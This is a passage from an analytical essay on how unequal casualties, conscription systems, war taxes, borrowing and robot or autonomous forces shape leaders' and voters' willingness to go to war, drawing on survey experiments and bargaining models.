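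Data on communities can't prove that poorer individuals were more likely to die, since the soldiers from a poor county might have come from its richer families. Kriner and Shen think that is unlikely. Within cities, the dead came from neighbourhoods poorer than the city average. Military pay and benefits also attract people with few other prospects, and recruits with less education are less likely to get skilled jobs away from combat. The pattern was similar for those wounded in Iraq and Afghanistan. The poorest three tenths of communities had about 50 per cent more wounded than the richest three tenths. The poorest tenth was an exception, apparently because fewer of its young people meet the military's entry requirements.

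A gap of this size creates hardly any bias if the pivotal voter lives in a middle-income community, because those communities hold 40 per cent of the population and suffered 39 per cent of the Iraq deaths. The richest three tenths of the population suffered 23 per cent of the deaths. If they decide, because they vote more or give more to campaigns, their bias is about 1.3, assuming that they receive 30 per cent of the gains and that deaths are the only costs. That is below the 1.5 that a leader's bias had to exceed for the leader to want war in the earlier example of an even contest between two equally rich countries.

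The income gap is therefore too small to explain much on its own. A more important inequality may be between the few families and towns that lose someone and the rest. In *Iraq Casualties and GOP Vote Share*, a review of research on the war's electoral effects, Musgrave quotes Kriner and Shen's finding that most American counties had lost no one in battle in Iraq by November 2006.

### Choosing whose deaths to risk

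Unequal deaths are more dangerous if the government can direct them away from the voters it needs. Atkinson, Fahey and colleagues argue in *Conscription Systems, Political Survival, and Battlefield Deaths* (2021) that some kinds of draft allow this. Universal conscription calls up all of a country's young men or chooses among them by lottery, while selective conscription gives the government some discretion over who serves. Napoleon's government let citizens buy their way out of the army, and North Korea exempts the children of its political and military elite. During the First World War, Britain excluded Ireland from conscription to appease Irish nationalists.

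Atkinson and colleagues classified the armies of countries that fought conventional wars since 1800 by how they recruited soldiers. Those with selective conscription lost about 13,000 more soldiers per war than those with universal conscription or volunteers, nearly triple the baseline. The difference was larger among countries that had started the war. Countries with selective conscription also tended to fight shorter wars and were more likely to win, as one might expect if their leaders felt free to use tactics that lose more soldiers.

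Vietnam is a closer test, because the United States replaced its selective draft with a lottery at the end of 1969. Before the lottery, death rates were 32 per cent higher in counties with uncompetitive elections than in counties that either party might win. Afterwards, death rates fell faster in the uncompetitive counties, until the two rates were equal. Total deaths also fell, but President Nixon had begun withdrawing troops months before the lottery, so this is weak evidence that spreading the risk more fairly changed his strategy.

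The convergence between counties is better evidence that the old draft had spared some voters more than others, but it does not show that anyone arranged this to win elections. Local boards ran the draft, and competitive counties may have had more young men with grounds for deferment. Whether or not a government planned it, sheltering the voters who matter most would make war easier for it to sustain.

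### What happens when people learn of the gap

Many Americans do not know that poorer areas have lost more people in war than richer ones. In May 2011, Kriner and Shen asked 1,010 adults which parts of the country the American troops killed in Iraq and Afghanistan came from. About 45 per cent said that rich and poor areas had lost similar shares, and about as many said that poorer areas had lost more. The answers seem to have depended partly on party, as 57 per cent of Republicans thought the sacrifice was equal, compared with 30 per cent of Democrats.

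Kriner and Shen also tested whether learning about unequal casualties changes opinions. In September 2007, they told some participants in a national survey that many of the more than 3,700 Americans killed in Iraq came from disadvantaged communities. In this group, 62 per cent called the war a mistake, compared with 56 per cent of those told nothing about inequality. A third group, told that the sacrifice was equal, answered much like the second, which suggests that most people assume equality unless told otherwise.

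In a second experiment, in 2009, Kriner and Shen asked participants how many deaths would be acceptable to achieve various aims in future wars. All the participants first learned how many Americans had died in four past wars, and some also learned that poor communities had suffered higher death rates in most of them. Those told of the inequality would accept significantly fewer deaths to stabilise Liberia, end Iran's nuclear programme or capture al-Qaeda members in Somalia, but not significantly fewer to stop ethnic cleansing in Darfur. The effects were stronger among people whose communities had lost a disproportionate number of soldiers in Iraq.

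The information did not change anyone's own risk, so these people were reacting to costs that others bore. In the bargaining model's terms, it seems to have raised their cost weight. Kriner and Shen expect that a sustained national debate would have a much larger effect than one sentence in a survey. It might, but politicians would also dispute the figures, and the 2011 poll suggests that many people would then believe their own party.

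### Local deaths and elections

If voters care mainly about losses near home, governments should lose more votes in places with more casualties. Karol and Miguel (2007), in *The Electoral Cost of War*, tested this by comparing the change in George W. Bush's vote between 2000 and his re-election in 2004 with the number of dead and wounded per head in each state. Bush did worse in states with more casualties, and they estimate that he would have won nearly 2 per cent more of the national vote without the roughly 10,000 casualties suffered by election day. Calling up reservists had no separate effect on his vote.

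Comparing states can't reveal an effect that the war had on Bush's vote equally in all of them. Karol and Miguel accept that the war may have gained him votes nationally even as casualties lost him some locally. Other researchers, including Christopher Gelpi, Jason Reifler and Peter Feaver, concluded that the war helped him on balance.

By the 2006 congressional elections, losses were heavier and the war was less popular. Kriner and Shen found that in 33 Senate races, each extra death per million residents was associated with a fall of 1.36 percentage points in the Republican vote since 2000. At that rate, ten more deaths per million would have lowered a Republican candidate's vote by almost 14 points, which is hard to believe and probably reflects the small number of races. Their county figures, as Musgrave reports them, show a smaller effect. A large increase in a county's death rate (two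 standard deviations) lowered a Republican incumbent's vote by almost one point.

*Iraq Casualties and the 2006 Senate Elections* found that in places the war had barely touched, Republican candidates generally did no worse than in 2000. Voters in the two lucky districts of the earlier example would behave the same way. Musgrave concludes that casualties could change the result of a close presidential election but would not make an incumbent lose by a landslide.

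The reaction is also short-lived. *When War Hits Home* (Althaus, Bramlett and Gimpel, 2012) found that local deaths in Iraq reduced support for the war more than national deaths did, but that the effect faded rapidly. Research by Scott Gartner and Gary Segura, described in UC Davis' *War Casualties and the Presidential Election*, found that members of Congress did worse in the 2006 election if their districts had lost a disproportionate number of soldiers in the weeks before the vote. If a war's deaths fall on different towns in different months, most voters may never be reacting to a recent local loss at the same time.

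Wounded soldiers had even less effect, although there were more than seven of them for every death in Iraq and Afghanistan. Kriner and Shen found no clear relationship between the number of wounded from a state and its Senate results in 2006. In their 2014 online survey, 44 per cent of participants who were told that 2,312 Americans had died in Afghanistan judged the war a success, compared with 59 per cent of those told instead that 17,674 had been wounded. Raising the number of wounded to 217,674, by including estimated brain injuries and mental disorders, made almost no difference. The survey had only 337 participants, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but these results give a leader who worries mainly about votes little reason to give much weight to injuries.

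### Seeing the cost or bearing it

Local deaths might change votes because people care more about their neighbours, or because they learn about the war from local news. Karol and Miguel think the news explanation is more likely. On average, newspapers in a dead soldier's home state published more than 15 articles about the death. Readers who saw many of these reports may have thought national losses were higher than they were.

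*Losing on the Home Front?* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence for this, using surveys of 26,776 people in nine countries with troops in Afghanistan. Pollsters had not timed their interviews around the fighting, so some people happened to answer just after soldiers had died and others did not. Deaths increased news coverage and public demand for withdrawal. But when a major sporting match took place around the same time, the deaths received less coverage and had a significantly weaker effect on opinion. The matches did not make the deaths any less serious, so the public was responding to the losses it saw.

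Visible losses don't always turn people against a war. Palaima's (2011) review of Kriner and Shen's book *The Casualty Gap* reports their finding that high local losses are less likely to do so in the Deep South, where people remember the Civil War dead as noble. In Germany, losses in the First World War seem to have increased nationalism. *War and Nationalism*, which used records of 7.5 million dead and wounded German soldiers, found that support for right-wing nationalist parties between the wars was 2.6 points higher in counties where an unusually high proportion of these casualties had died. The effect came from civilians rather than veterans and was concentrated in areas that already had a tradition of commemorating war.

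Kriner and Shen (2020), in *Battlefield Casualties and Ballot-Box Defeat*, found that in the 2016 presidential election Donald Trump gained more votes in states and counties that had lost more soldiers since 2001. The county-level relationship remained after they adjusted for income, education, race and the number of veterans. They calculated that slightly lower military death rates in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin could have made Hillary Clinton president.

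Reason's *Did 15 Years of War Win the Presidency for Donald Trump?* gives grounds for doubt. Only 11 to 13 per cent of voters in those three states named foreign policy as the most important issue, and most of that group did not vote for Trump. His gains were also closely related to poverty and unemployment, and in an election this close many factors could each have changed the result. Voters may also not have known what he would do, since he promised both a stronger military and fewer wars. Even if Kriner and Shen are right, voters punished the party that had not started the Iraq war, thirteen years after the invasion, and a president deciding whether to invade could easily ignore a penalty like that.

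### When the risk is one's own

The Vietnam draft lottery provides unusually good evidence on how personal risk affects support for war, because it assigned the risk of being drafted at random. Young men received numbers according to their birthdays, and the army called up the lowest numbers first. In *The Draft Lottery and Attitudes Towards the Vietnam War* (2009), Daniel Bergan found that students with numbers likely to be called were more in favour of immediate withdrawal.

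In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker studied men who had been interviewed in 1965, as final-year high-school students, and again in 1973. Men with low numbers in the Vietnam draft lottery, who were more likely to be called up, had become more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. Military service did not account for the difference, so the threat of being drafted was apparently enough to cause it.

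Traces of these differences remained in the 1990s, long after the danger of being drafted had passed. Members of Congress, by contrast, largely returned to supporting the draft once their own sons were too old for it. Perhaps a young man who expects to be sent to war forms political loyalties that outlast the threat, whereas a senator's loyalties are already settled. In both cases, people became less willing to support a policy when it put them or their sons at greater risk.

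In a survey experiment for *Drafting Support for War* (2011), Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky described a possible war to Americans and varied whether the army would use conscripts or volunteers. Conscription reduced support, apparently because respondents were concerned about their own interests. A volunteer army removes most people's fear of having to fight, and replacing soldiers with machines could remove that fear for everyone else.

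Countries with conscription do not necessarily fight less. In *Shouldering the Soldiering*, Joseph Vasquez (2005) found that democracies with conscript armies suffered fewer casualties than those with volunteer armies, which is consistent with the idea that voters with sons in the army restrain their governments. But Seung-Whan Choi and Patrick James (2003) found that countries with conscription were more likely to get involved in military disputes, and Jeffrey Pickering (2011) found them more likely to use force abroad.

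Part of the explanation may be that countries expecting war are more likely to introduce conscription. South Korea, for example, has a draft because it has a dangerous neighbour. Conscription also gives a government many soldiers at low wages, whereas a volunteer army has to compete with civilian employers. A draft can therefore spread the burden of war to more voters while reducing what the government pays to fight it. This burden restrains a government only if it has reason to fear the families of its conscripts. A dictator who can draft peasants without consequence gets the soldiers without the restraint.

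Even in a democracy, the restraint may come late. The United States fought in Vietnam for years with a largely conscript army. The lottery studies show that young men at risk of being drafted wanted the country to withdraw, but men in their early twenties were a small part of the electorate, and before 1971 most states set the voting age at 21.

### Do casualties matter as much as success or party?

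Some political scientists doubt that the public reacts to casualties alone. In *Success Matters* (2005), Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler argue that Americans' tolerance for deaths in Iraq depended on whether they thought the war was right and, above all, whether they expected it to succeed. On this view, a public that believes it is winning will accept considerable losses, and deaths reduce support most when they seem pointless.

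Voters who accept more deaths when victory is more likely are weighing costs against expected gains, as the bargaining model assumes. The effects of casualties and success on support are also hard to separate, because people use casualties to judge success. In Kriner and Shen's 2014 experiment, the death toll affected how many people thought the war in Afghanistan had succeeded. Casualties may therefore reduce support indirectly, by making victory look less likely.

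In *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), Adam Berinsky objects that most people know little about a war's costs and follow the politicians they trust. Support therefore holds up when the parties agree on a war but splits along party lines when they disagree. Berinsky found that many Americans misjudged the number of deaths in Iraq, and that telling them the correct figure did not change their support for the war. If he is right, the public may be only as cautious about war as party leaders are, even if the deaths fall on everyone equally.

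But party cues can't explain the results of the draft lottery, because men with low and high numbers heard the same politicians and differed only in their birthdays. Party cues can't easily explain the findings of Fetzer and colleagues either, since party positions don't change with the timing of big football matches. These studies show that exposure and visible losses affect opinion. Berinsky's evidence is more persuasive about the overall level of support for a war in a country where most people have no personal stake in it.

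Both may therefore be right about different people. People with low draft numbers have a strong reason to think about a war for themselves, while those who will lose nothing from it can follow their party. Unequal exposure would then give party leaders more influence, because more voters would have no need to check what those leaders tell them.

### Russia's war in Ukraine

Russia shows how a government can try to keep war deaths away from the people who might threaten it. The news outlet Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service count Russian deaths in Ukraine from obituaries, social media posts, official records and graves. By the end of 2025 they had confirmed more than 150,000 by name, and the true number is certainly higher. Using data of this kind, Alexey Bessudnov found in *Ethnic and regional inequalities in Russian military fatalities in Ukraine* (2023) that death rates were highest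 among men from poor parts of Siberia and the Far East, and lowest among those from Moscow and St Petersburg.

Buryats and Tuvans, two ethnic minorities from poor regions of Siberia, made up a larger share of the dead than of the population. Poverty may explain much of this gap, rather than a policy of sending minorities to die, because military pay is higher relative to local wages in those regions. The count may also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a death in a village is more likely to be reported than one in a large city.

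In September 2022, President Putin ordered the mobilisation of about 300,000 reservists, which briefly spread the risk of being sent to fight more widely among Russians. The share of Russians who preferred peace talks to continued fighting rose from 44 per cent in August to 57 per cent in October, according to the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster. Other events, including Russian defeats near Kharkiv, may have contributed, but the rise is consistent with the American draft studies. Stated support for the army's actions still stayed above 70 per cent.

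These answers are hard to interpret in a country that prosecutes people for criticising the war. Philipp Chapkovski and Max Schaub (2022) compared direct questions with a method that lets people indicate their view without stating it. When asked directly, 68 per cent of their online sample said they supported the war, but the indirect method put support at 53 per cent. Fear may therefore hide some of the effect of casualties on support, and polls can't easily show whether more of that effect is hidden in the regions that have lost the most.

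After the mobilisation, the Russian government relied mainly on paying recruits. In July 2024, it doubled the federal signing bonus to 400,000 roubles, and the city of Moscow offered another 1.9 million, more than many Russians earn in a year. The families of the dead also receive large payments. This money compensates poor households for some of the war's harm, and it may weaken the anger that a draft would cause. Other people can also ignore volunteers more easily than neighbours who are forced to go. But the state has to keep offering enough to attract new volunteers, so the treasury takes on some of the burden that most Russian families are spared.

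## Debt, taxes and who pays for war

A government that pays volunteers to fight, or buys machines to fight in their place, has to get the money from someone. If it borrows, later taxpayers, who have no vote on the war, pay part of the bill. If it taxes the rich, the middle-income voter pays less than an equal share. Under either method, the people whose support the government needs can pay much less for a war than it costs the country.

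### From war taxes to borrowing

The United States used to raise taxes even for small wars. It did so for the War of 1812, according to Law & Liberty's *Let’s Get Real about War*, and war taxes remained usual through the Second World War. President Lyndon Johnson delayed a tax for the Vietnam War because he feared that people who had to pay for the war would stop supporting it and start to question his social programmes too. He eventually agreed to one, which the political scientist Sarah Kreps calls the country's last war tax in the Niskanen Center's *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018). The government borrowed the entire cost of the later wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and cut taxes under President George W. Bush.

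Tankel, in *How Are America's Wars Financed?*, summarises Kreps's explanation in *Taxing Wars* of why American voters oppose war taxes. Since 1945 the United States has fought only limited wars, which few voters think are worth a sacrifice. Peacetime taxes also stayed high after the Second World War to pay for the welfare state, so voters resist any further increase. When Kreps asked Americans why they opposed a war tax, some wondered whether a tax on walking or breathing would come next. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2013), in *Political Parties at War*, studied American war finance from 1789 to 2010 and traced the choice of war taxes partly to the parties' own fiscal interests.

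Borrowing spreads the cost of war unevenly over later taxpayers. The War Prevention Initiative describes research finding that inequality rises after a war if the government relies on ordinary borrowing, especially if it also relies on sales taxes or cuts taxes. Inequality falls if the government sells war bonds to low- and middle-income households and taxes income and property. When sales taxes are used to repay war debt, a poor family may be paying interest to a richer family that lent the money.

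Easy credit seems to make countries spend more on their armed forces. The political scientist Matt DiGiuseppe told the Niskanen Center that, in data starting in 1980, countries' military spending rose when their credit improved and fell when it worsened. Countries facing a threat spent more only if they could borrow. He has also found that countries with access to credit get into conflicts more often, though they may differ from other countries in ways that affect how often they fight. Under his theory, global military spending should have risen along with the supply of credit. It has not, but he thinks the worldwide figures are too poor to settle the matter.

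Cheap debt may better explain why wars last than why they begin. In Tankel's roundtable, the policy analyst Anthony Dworkin argues that presidents often fight to avoid blame for a bad outcome. Johnson, for example, feared becoming the president who lost Vietnam. Dworkin also doubts that voters have become inattentive, because the Iraq war helped Barack Obama win the Democratic nomination and the presidency in 2008. But that election came five years after the invasion, and a war tax would have given voters a reason to object sooner.

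### What a war tax does to support

Governments may find it easier to levy taxes for popular wars and borrow for the others, so the historical record can't show how much a tax reduces support. Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) therefore ran experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, reported in *Borrowing Support for War*. They described a hypothetical war and varied whether the government would pay for it with a special tax or, as in recent wars, from the existing budget and debt.

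Daily Kos' *When people have to pay a discrete tax to fund it war is less popular* reports that a tax to pay for a war reduced support for it by an average of 10 percentage points in a sample of 2,500 Americans and 12 in a sample of 2,122 Britons. Support fell by about 8 points for a war in the national interest and 12 for a war to promote values. For a war to defend a key ally, the tax reduced support from 51.7 to 43.6 per cent. In a follow-up with Americans, a tax lowered support by 12 points and casualties lowered it by 20. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, the effect appeared among supporters of different parties and reached 16 points in some comparisons.

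A shift of 10 points could matter to a government with a divided public. Kriner, Lechase and Cappella Zielinski (2018), in *Self-interest, partisanship, and the conditional influence of taxation on support for war*, provide evidence that respondents are not simply reacting to the word "tax". Such a reaction would reveal little about how they weigh the cost of a war. In their experiments on Americans, broad taxes that fell relatively heavily on people with low incomes reduced support for war, but taxes on the wealthy did not. Partisanship also affected the answers, so people were not considering only their own tax bills. Even so, Kant's argument that citizens will hesitate to pay for a war seems to apply mainly to taxes that they expect to pay themselves.

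### When the rich pay for the equipment

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), the political scientist Jonathan Caverley builds a theory of war on this difference. He argues that ordinary voters in rich democracies can be as aggressive as any despot if someone else pays. He assumes that everyone benefits equally from security, and that governments follow the median voter, the person in the middle of the income range.

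Suppose the three districts in the earlier example are instead income groups of equal size, earning 20, 40 and 120. As before, a war would bring each group benefits worth 5 and cost the country 18. If the cost is soldiers' lives and the deaths fall equally, each group would lose 6, so all three oppose the war.

Suppose the army instead fights with equipment, at the same total cost, and the government pays for it with a 10 per cent income tax. The groups then pay 2, 4 and 12. The two poorer groups gain more than they pay and outvote the richest, although the war still costs the country more than it gains. The middle group receives a third of the benefits and pays two ninths of the cost, which gives it a political bias of 1.5. It would support the war until the total cost reached 22.5, so it may favour expensive equipment even where soldiers would do the same job at lower cost.

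More inequality strengthens the effect. If the richest group earned 240, the middle group's share of the bill would fall from 4 to 2.4. Borrowing can lead the rich to support the war as well. With the original incomes, if the government borrowed two thirds of the money, the richest group would pay only 4 now. All three groups would then favour the war if they ignored the debt.

A government can fight a war by relying more on money and less on its own people, as France did in Algeria. Between 1955 and 1957, French troop numbers there grew two and a half times, while spending grew about eightfold. Many of the troops were conscripts, but exemptions spared much of the middle class, and the army left most of the fighting to professionals and local recruits. In September 1957, 51 per cent of French people named the war as the country's most important problem, but only 9 per cent named it as the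 most important for themselves and their families.

### The evidence for Caverley's theory

In surveys from 37 democracies, people with lower incomes were more likely to want higher military spending. In the United States and Israel, they were also more willing to use the military as a tool of foreign policy. Caverley's theory predicts this pattern (*Analyses of public opinion*, 2014), whereas many liberals and Marxists have thought that the rich are the main supporters of militarism, which would make them the keenest on military spending. Caverley summarised the survey results two years later in a debate about the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 12* (2016), by Lake, Coyne and colleagues.

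In Good Authority, Caverley divided respondents to a 2013 Israeli election survey into five income groups. In the poorest group 73 per cent wanted more defence spending, compared with 23 per cent in the richest. Almost twice as many people in the poorest group as in the richest opposed evacuating any settlement in the occupied territories, though some may have been thinking of the subsidised housing there. But income made little difference to whether people thought building up military strength or concentrating on peace talks was the better way to prevent war with Arab countries. That question comes closest to the choice between force and a deal, and Caverley accepts that the answers don't fit his theory well.

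Caverley (2014) also compared countries in *Analyses of arming and war*, using new measures of how much equipment a country has for each soldier. Democracies with more equipment per soldier were more likely to use military means to try to change the international status quo, but non-democracies showed no such pattern. This fits the theory, though a democracy might also buy aircraft and missiles because it already expects to intervene abroad.

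The results for inequality are harder to explain. Extremely unequal democracies had less equipment per soldier and were less aggressive than moderately unequal ones. Caverley suggests that the median voter in such countries may be too poor to accept even a small tax, or that the rich may really be in charge. He admits these explanations are ad hoc.

Most of Lake and colleagues' objections concern the median voter. David Lake notes that the same theory predicts taxes and spending poorly in other policy areas. Income taxes may fall mainly on the rich, but payroll and consumption taxes do not, and the rich have other sources of influence, such as campaign donations. He also expects autocracies to be even more aggressive, because their rulers can tax and conscript the poor. Caverley replies that modern war is expensive and the poor have little money to take. As for the theory's poor predictions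 in other policy areas, he suggests that voters may treat defence more like insurance than like a transfer from the rich, and that insurance appeals more to the middle class.

Elizabeth Saunders doubts that voters who pay little attention to foreign policy would demand wars. They might instead leave the decision to the leader, in which case cheaper wars would make a country's behaviour less predictable but not necessarily more aggressive. Caverley accepts that voters rarely initiate wars, but argues that leaders must still keep them content, which is easier when a war threatens neither their lives nor their incomes.

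This more modest claim fits the evidence better than the idea that the public demands war. It is also consistent with the tax cuts that accompanied the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, when the rich were not paying for the fighting either. In March 2006, a bad time for the United States in Iraq, only 39 per cent of Americans said the war had affected them personally for the worse.

### Cheaper ways to buy support

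A war's low cost does not fully explain why a government would choose it, because the government could help the people who would gain from war in some other way. In Davis's model, introduced earlier, that alternative fails only if too much of the money is lost in transferring it between the group that gains from war and the group that gains from peace.

In Davis's numerical example, peace gives the country 6, and war gives it either 7 or 1, at even odds. The pro-war group dislikes risk, so it would be as happy with a certain 2.65 as with that gamble. If the country fights, 90 per cent of any money taken from the pro-war group reaches the other group. The table uses his formula to show how much influence the pro-war group needs, relative to the other group, for the government to choose war.

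| Share of a peacetime transfer that reaches the pro-war group | Relative influence needed for war |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 |
| 30% | 2.4 |
| 40% | 9.5 |
| 50% | No amount is enough |

At 50 per cent, the government can give the pro-war group almost 3 in peacetime if the group is influential enough. This is more than war is worth to the group, so extra influence gets it a larger payment instead of a war.

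If taxing the pro-war group after a war were equally wasteful in the 30 per cent case, the influence needed would rise from 2.4 to about 5.3, because the government would find it harder to compensate everyone else. Davis sees this kind of compensation in the First World War. Countries such as Britain, France and the United States taxed war profits and high incomes steeply after left-wing groups demanded that the rich share the sacrifice. He argues that these taxes helped sustain support for the war. If he is right, a war tax on the rich can make a war easier to continue, whereas a tax on everyone makes voters more reluctant to support it.

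Jackson and Morelli take the decider's shares of the gains and losses as given in their ratio B. Davis's model suggests that these shares depend partly on what else the government can do with its money. Two countries could have equally powerful arms industries and leaders equally eager to please them, yet only one might go to war, because the other can cheaply support its arms factories in peacetime. Estimating B from the industry's profits and influence alone would miss this difference.

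Davis applies the model to the American Revolution. Britain's trade restrictions cost the colonies only about 0.6 per cent of their income, while the war may have caused the largest fall in income in American history. But British policy weighed heavily on merchants and tobacco planters, who were unusually influential in politics. Colonial governments taxed and spent very little, so they could hardly have offered these groups a subsidy instead of going to war. Davis does not present the case as proof. Many colonists also wanted to govern themselves, which no subsidy would have given them.

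Debt fits the model because future taxpayers are an easy group to take money from. When the United States invaded Iraq, interest rates were low, and the government could borrow to spare current taxpayers. Davis adds that it would have been politically awkward to compensate oil companies and military contractors for a war that did not happen. This argument is less convincing for the contractors, because the Pentagon buys weapons from them in peacetime too.

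Iraq also involved private information, which makes the waste in transfers matter more. If both sides know everything relevant, peace usually remains the better choice when transfers waste only a little. But if a government doesn't know how much its opponent will concede, even a slight drop in what peace is worth to it will lead it to demand more and run a greater risk of war. Giving the pro-war group more influence doesn't always raise this risk. It can make the government more cautious if transfers waste so little that the group does better in peace than in war.

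A leader who wants war in order to stay in office is harder to pay off. Citizens could promise him a comfortable retirement if he kept the peace and lost power, but once he left they would have no reason to pay for it. Davis notes that the obstacle is the citizens' inability to commit to paying, rather than waste in taxation, so even a country with an excellent tax system may be unable to buy peace from its own leader.

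## How robot forces change a leader's calculation

Replacing soldiers with machines can reduce a country's losses in a war, because fewer of its people die. It can also reduce the leader's share of the remaining losses, because voters may remove him over dead soldiers but probably not over wrecked machines. Both effects make a leader more willing to fight, so they are easy to confuse. But saving lives benefits the country, whereas protecting the leader from the losses only makes his interests differ more from everyone else's.

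An uncrewed system is a weapon or vehicle with no person aboard. A human operator often steers it from a distance, but an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human choosing each one. *Autonomous Weapons And Coercive Threats* lists three burdens of war that autonomous weapons reduce: deaths on the battlefield, the use of money and materials, and the political harm leaders suffer for choosing to fight. The country bears the first two, while the leader personally bears the political harm.

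### Which leaders robots shelter

Suppose a war would cause a country losses worth 0.1 of the disputed prize, made up of 0.06 in soldiers' lives and 0.04 in money. An elected president bears all of the loss in lives, because voters would punish him for it, and a quarter of the loss in money. A dictator who controls the press bears a tenth of each. Now suppose robots replace all the soldiers and add 0.02 to the financial cost.

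| | Cost to the country | Cost the president feels | Cost the dictator feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With soldiers | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| With robots | 0.06 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

The cost the dictator feels falls in proportion to the country's, so his cost weight stays at 0.1. The president's cost weight falls from 0.7 to 0.25 because the robots remove the cost he felt most. These figures are invented, but the more soldiers' deaths used to threaten a leader's career, the more robots should shelter him from the cost of war.

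A president might even prefer robots that make the war more expensive overall. If they added 0.08 to its cost instead of 0.02, the war would cost the country 0.12, but he would bear only 0.03. Caverley's middle-income voters have a similar reason to prefer costly equipment to soldiers.

War on the Rocks cites research showing that autocratic leaders are especially likely to seek armed drones. This suggests that sparing soldiers is not the main attraction, since that should appeal most to elected leaders. Autocrats may want drones partly for control at home. Troops have often refused to fire on their fellow citizens, but a drone force needs only a few operators, whom people loyal to the regime can supervise. Robots may also make war safer for a dictator. He has little to fear from voters, but heavy losses in a war can turn his army against him, and that danger may shrink if he needs fewer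 soldiers.

An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes the danger as moral hazard. It also notes that the earlier research it draws on lacked real-world examples.

### How cheaper war changes the limit on bias

Jackson and Morelli's model shows the effect of a fall in C, the cost of war itself. In the earlier example, two countries, each worth 100, had even odds of winning, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, and a leader with a bias above 3 could not reach a deal with an unbiased rival.

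The rival will pay no more for peace than the war would destroy of its own wealth, and the earlier formula gives the leader's demand. If C₁ is the fraction of the aggressor's wealth that war destroys and C₂ is the fraction of the rival's, a deal exists as long as

B ≤ (C₁ + G/2) / (G/2 − C₂)

The table applies this formula. It is a new calculation from the model, and the figures do not appear in Jackson and Morelli's paper.

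| Wealth the aggressor loses to destruction | Wealth the rival loses to destruction | Most the rival will pay | Bias above which no deal exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 3 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 1.67 |
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 0% | 10% | 10 | 2 |
| 10% | 0% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0% | 15% | 15 | 4 |

Halving the destruction on both sides lowers the limit from 3 to 1.67. If a war destroyed nothing, it would simply be a gamble over who owns what, and the rival would pay nothing to avoid it. Any leader with a bias above 1 would then attack. (The model assumes that leaders don't mind risk. A rival who disliked gambling would still pay something.)

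If only the aggressor's losses disappear, the limit is 2, because the rival would still suffer losses and will pay up to 10 to prevent a war. Protecting only the rival lowers the limit further, to 1.5, because a biased leader already discounts his own country's losses, while an unbiased rival counts its losses in full when deciding what to pay. A country that buys robots purely for defence may therefore become less willing to buy off a threatening neighbour. In practice the robots should also improve its odds of winning, which this calculation holds fixed.

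More destructive robots can leave more room for a deal. In the last row of the table, the aggressor loses nothing and its robots destroy 15 per cent of the rival's wealth. The limit rises to 4, but only because the rival now fears war enough to pay 15 to avoid it.

Robots can make war less destructive and also increase a leader's bias toward it. Suppose fear of the voters had kept a president's bias at 0.9, and robots double it to 1.8 while halving the destruction on both sides. With the old level of destruction, a leader with a bias of 1.8 would have settled for 3.3. Now he wants at least 6.1, and the rival will concede no more than 5, so no deal is possible. Neither change alone would have ruled one out. But doubling the bias may overstate the effect, because it assumes that robots also shelter the president from the consequences of defeat, and voters might still remove him for losing a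 province.

### Wars that robots can't settle

The model also assumes that a war ends with a winner who collects the spoils. The political scientist Erik Gartzke doubts that robots can deliver such a victory. In *Blood and robots* (2019), he expects automation to make conflict less decisive. He also expects it to make conflict more frequent, because leaders can use force with little debate at home.

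In Gartzke's view, fighting ends when both sides have learned what further fighting would bring. They need to learn how strong the enemy is and how much it is willing to suffer. In a battle between robots, they learn which side has the better machines, but not which side would give up first if people were dying. Gartzke contrasts this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and the citizens whom the computer counts as dead report to disintegration booths. Each planet would learn how much the other was willing to sacrifice, but nothing about its real weapons.

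The loser of a robot battle can therefore refuse to concede and build more robots. As an example of refusing to concede, Gartzke cites the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, which did great damage but did not make Saddam Hussein leave Kuwait. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) argues that air power failed again in the 2026 war against Iran, even with AI's help.

If only one country has robots, its opponent has no soldiers to shoot at on the battlefield. Gartzke expects some opponents to give in without a fight and others to attack the robot power's leaders, allies or civilians to force a settlement, especially because its use of robots suggests it can't tolerate many deaths. He cites the killing of 18 Americans in Mogadishu, which persuaded President Clinton to withdraw from Somalia.

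The side with better technology faces a similar temptation when the enemy won't surrender. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War with bombers that were supposed to spare them the casualties of trench warfare. The crews could rarely hit a precise target, and the Allies ended up bombing cities. Modern weapons are far more accurate, so mass killing is less likely to come about this way, but accuracy does not protect civilians from a government that has decided to target them.

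If Gartzke is right, robots may shift the harm of war from soldiers to civilians instead of removing it. An elected leader might then feel more of that harm than before, because the dead would include voters who had never expected to be in danger. This would restrain him only if he foresaw it, since a leader who expected a bloodless war would discover the harm only after starting one.

Gartzke also thinks robots could make conquest more attractive. Rich countries lost interest in ruling foreign territory partly because occupation takes so many people, and cheap ground robots could do much of the patrolling. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, this would raise G, the share of the loser's wealth that the winner can take. If G rose from 0.4 to 0.6 while C stayed at 0.1 on both sides, the limit on bias would fall from 3 to 2. Eliminating all of the aggressor's own losses would lower the limit by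 the same amount. Robots could also keep order at home, so rulers would need their citizens' loyalty less. Gartzke calls this highly speculative, but it would remove one of the main reasons for a ruler to care what war does to his people.

Robot forces could also make leaders more reluctant to fight. Gartzke suggests that some countries may come to depend so heavily on these forces that they hesitate to use them. Britain and Germany were similarly reluctant to use their main fleets in the First World War, and kept them in port for most of it because neither would risk losing its fleet in a decisive battle.

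### Whether cheap threats are believable

Lindsay is less willing than Gartzke to predict AI's overall effect. He argues that AI can change military power, the cost of war, countries' demands and their uncertainty about each other, and that these changes may have opposing effects. A stronger army should win concessions without fighting, but only if the opponent knows how strong it is. Many military uses of AI depend on secrecy or surprise, so a country that demonstrated them would help its opponent prepare.

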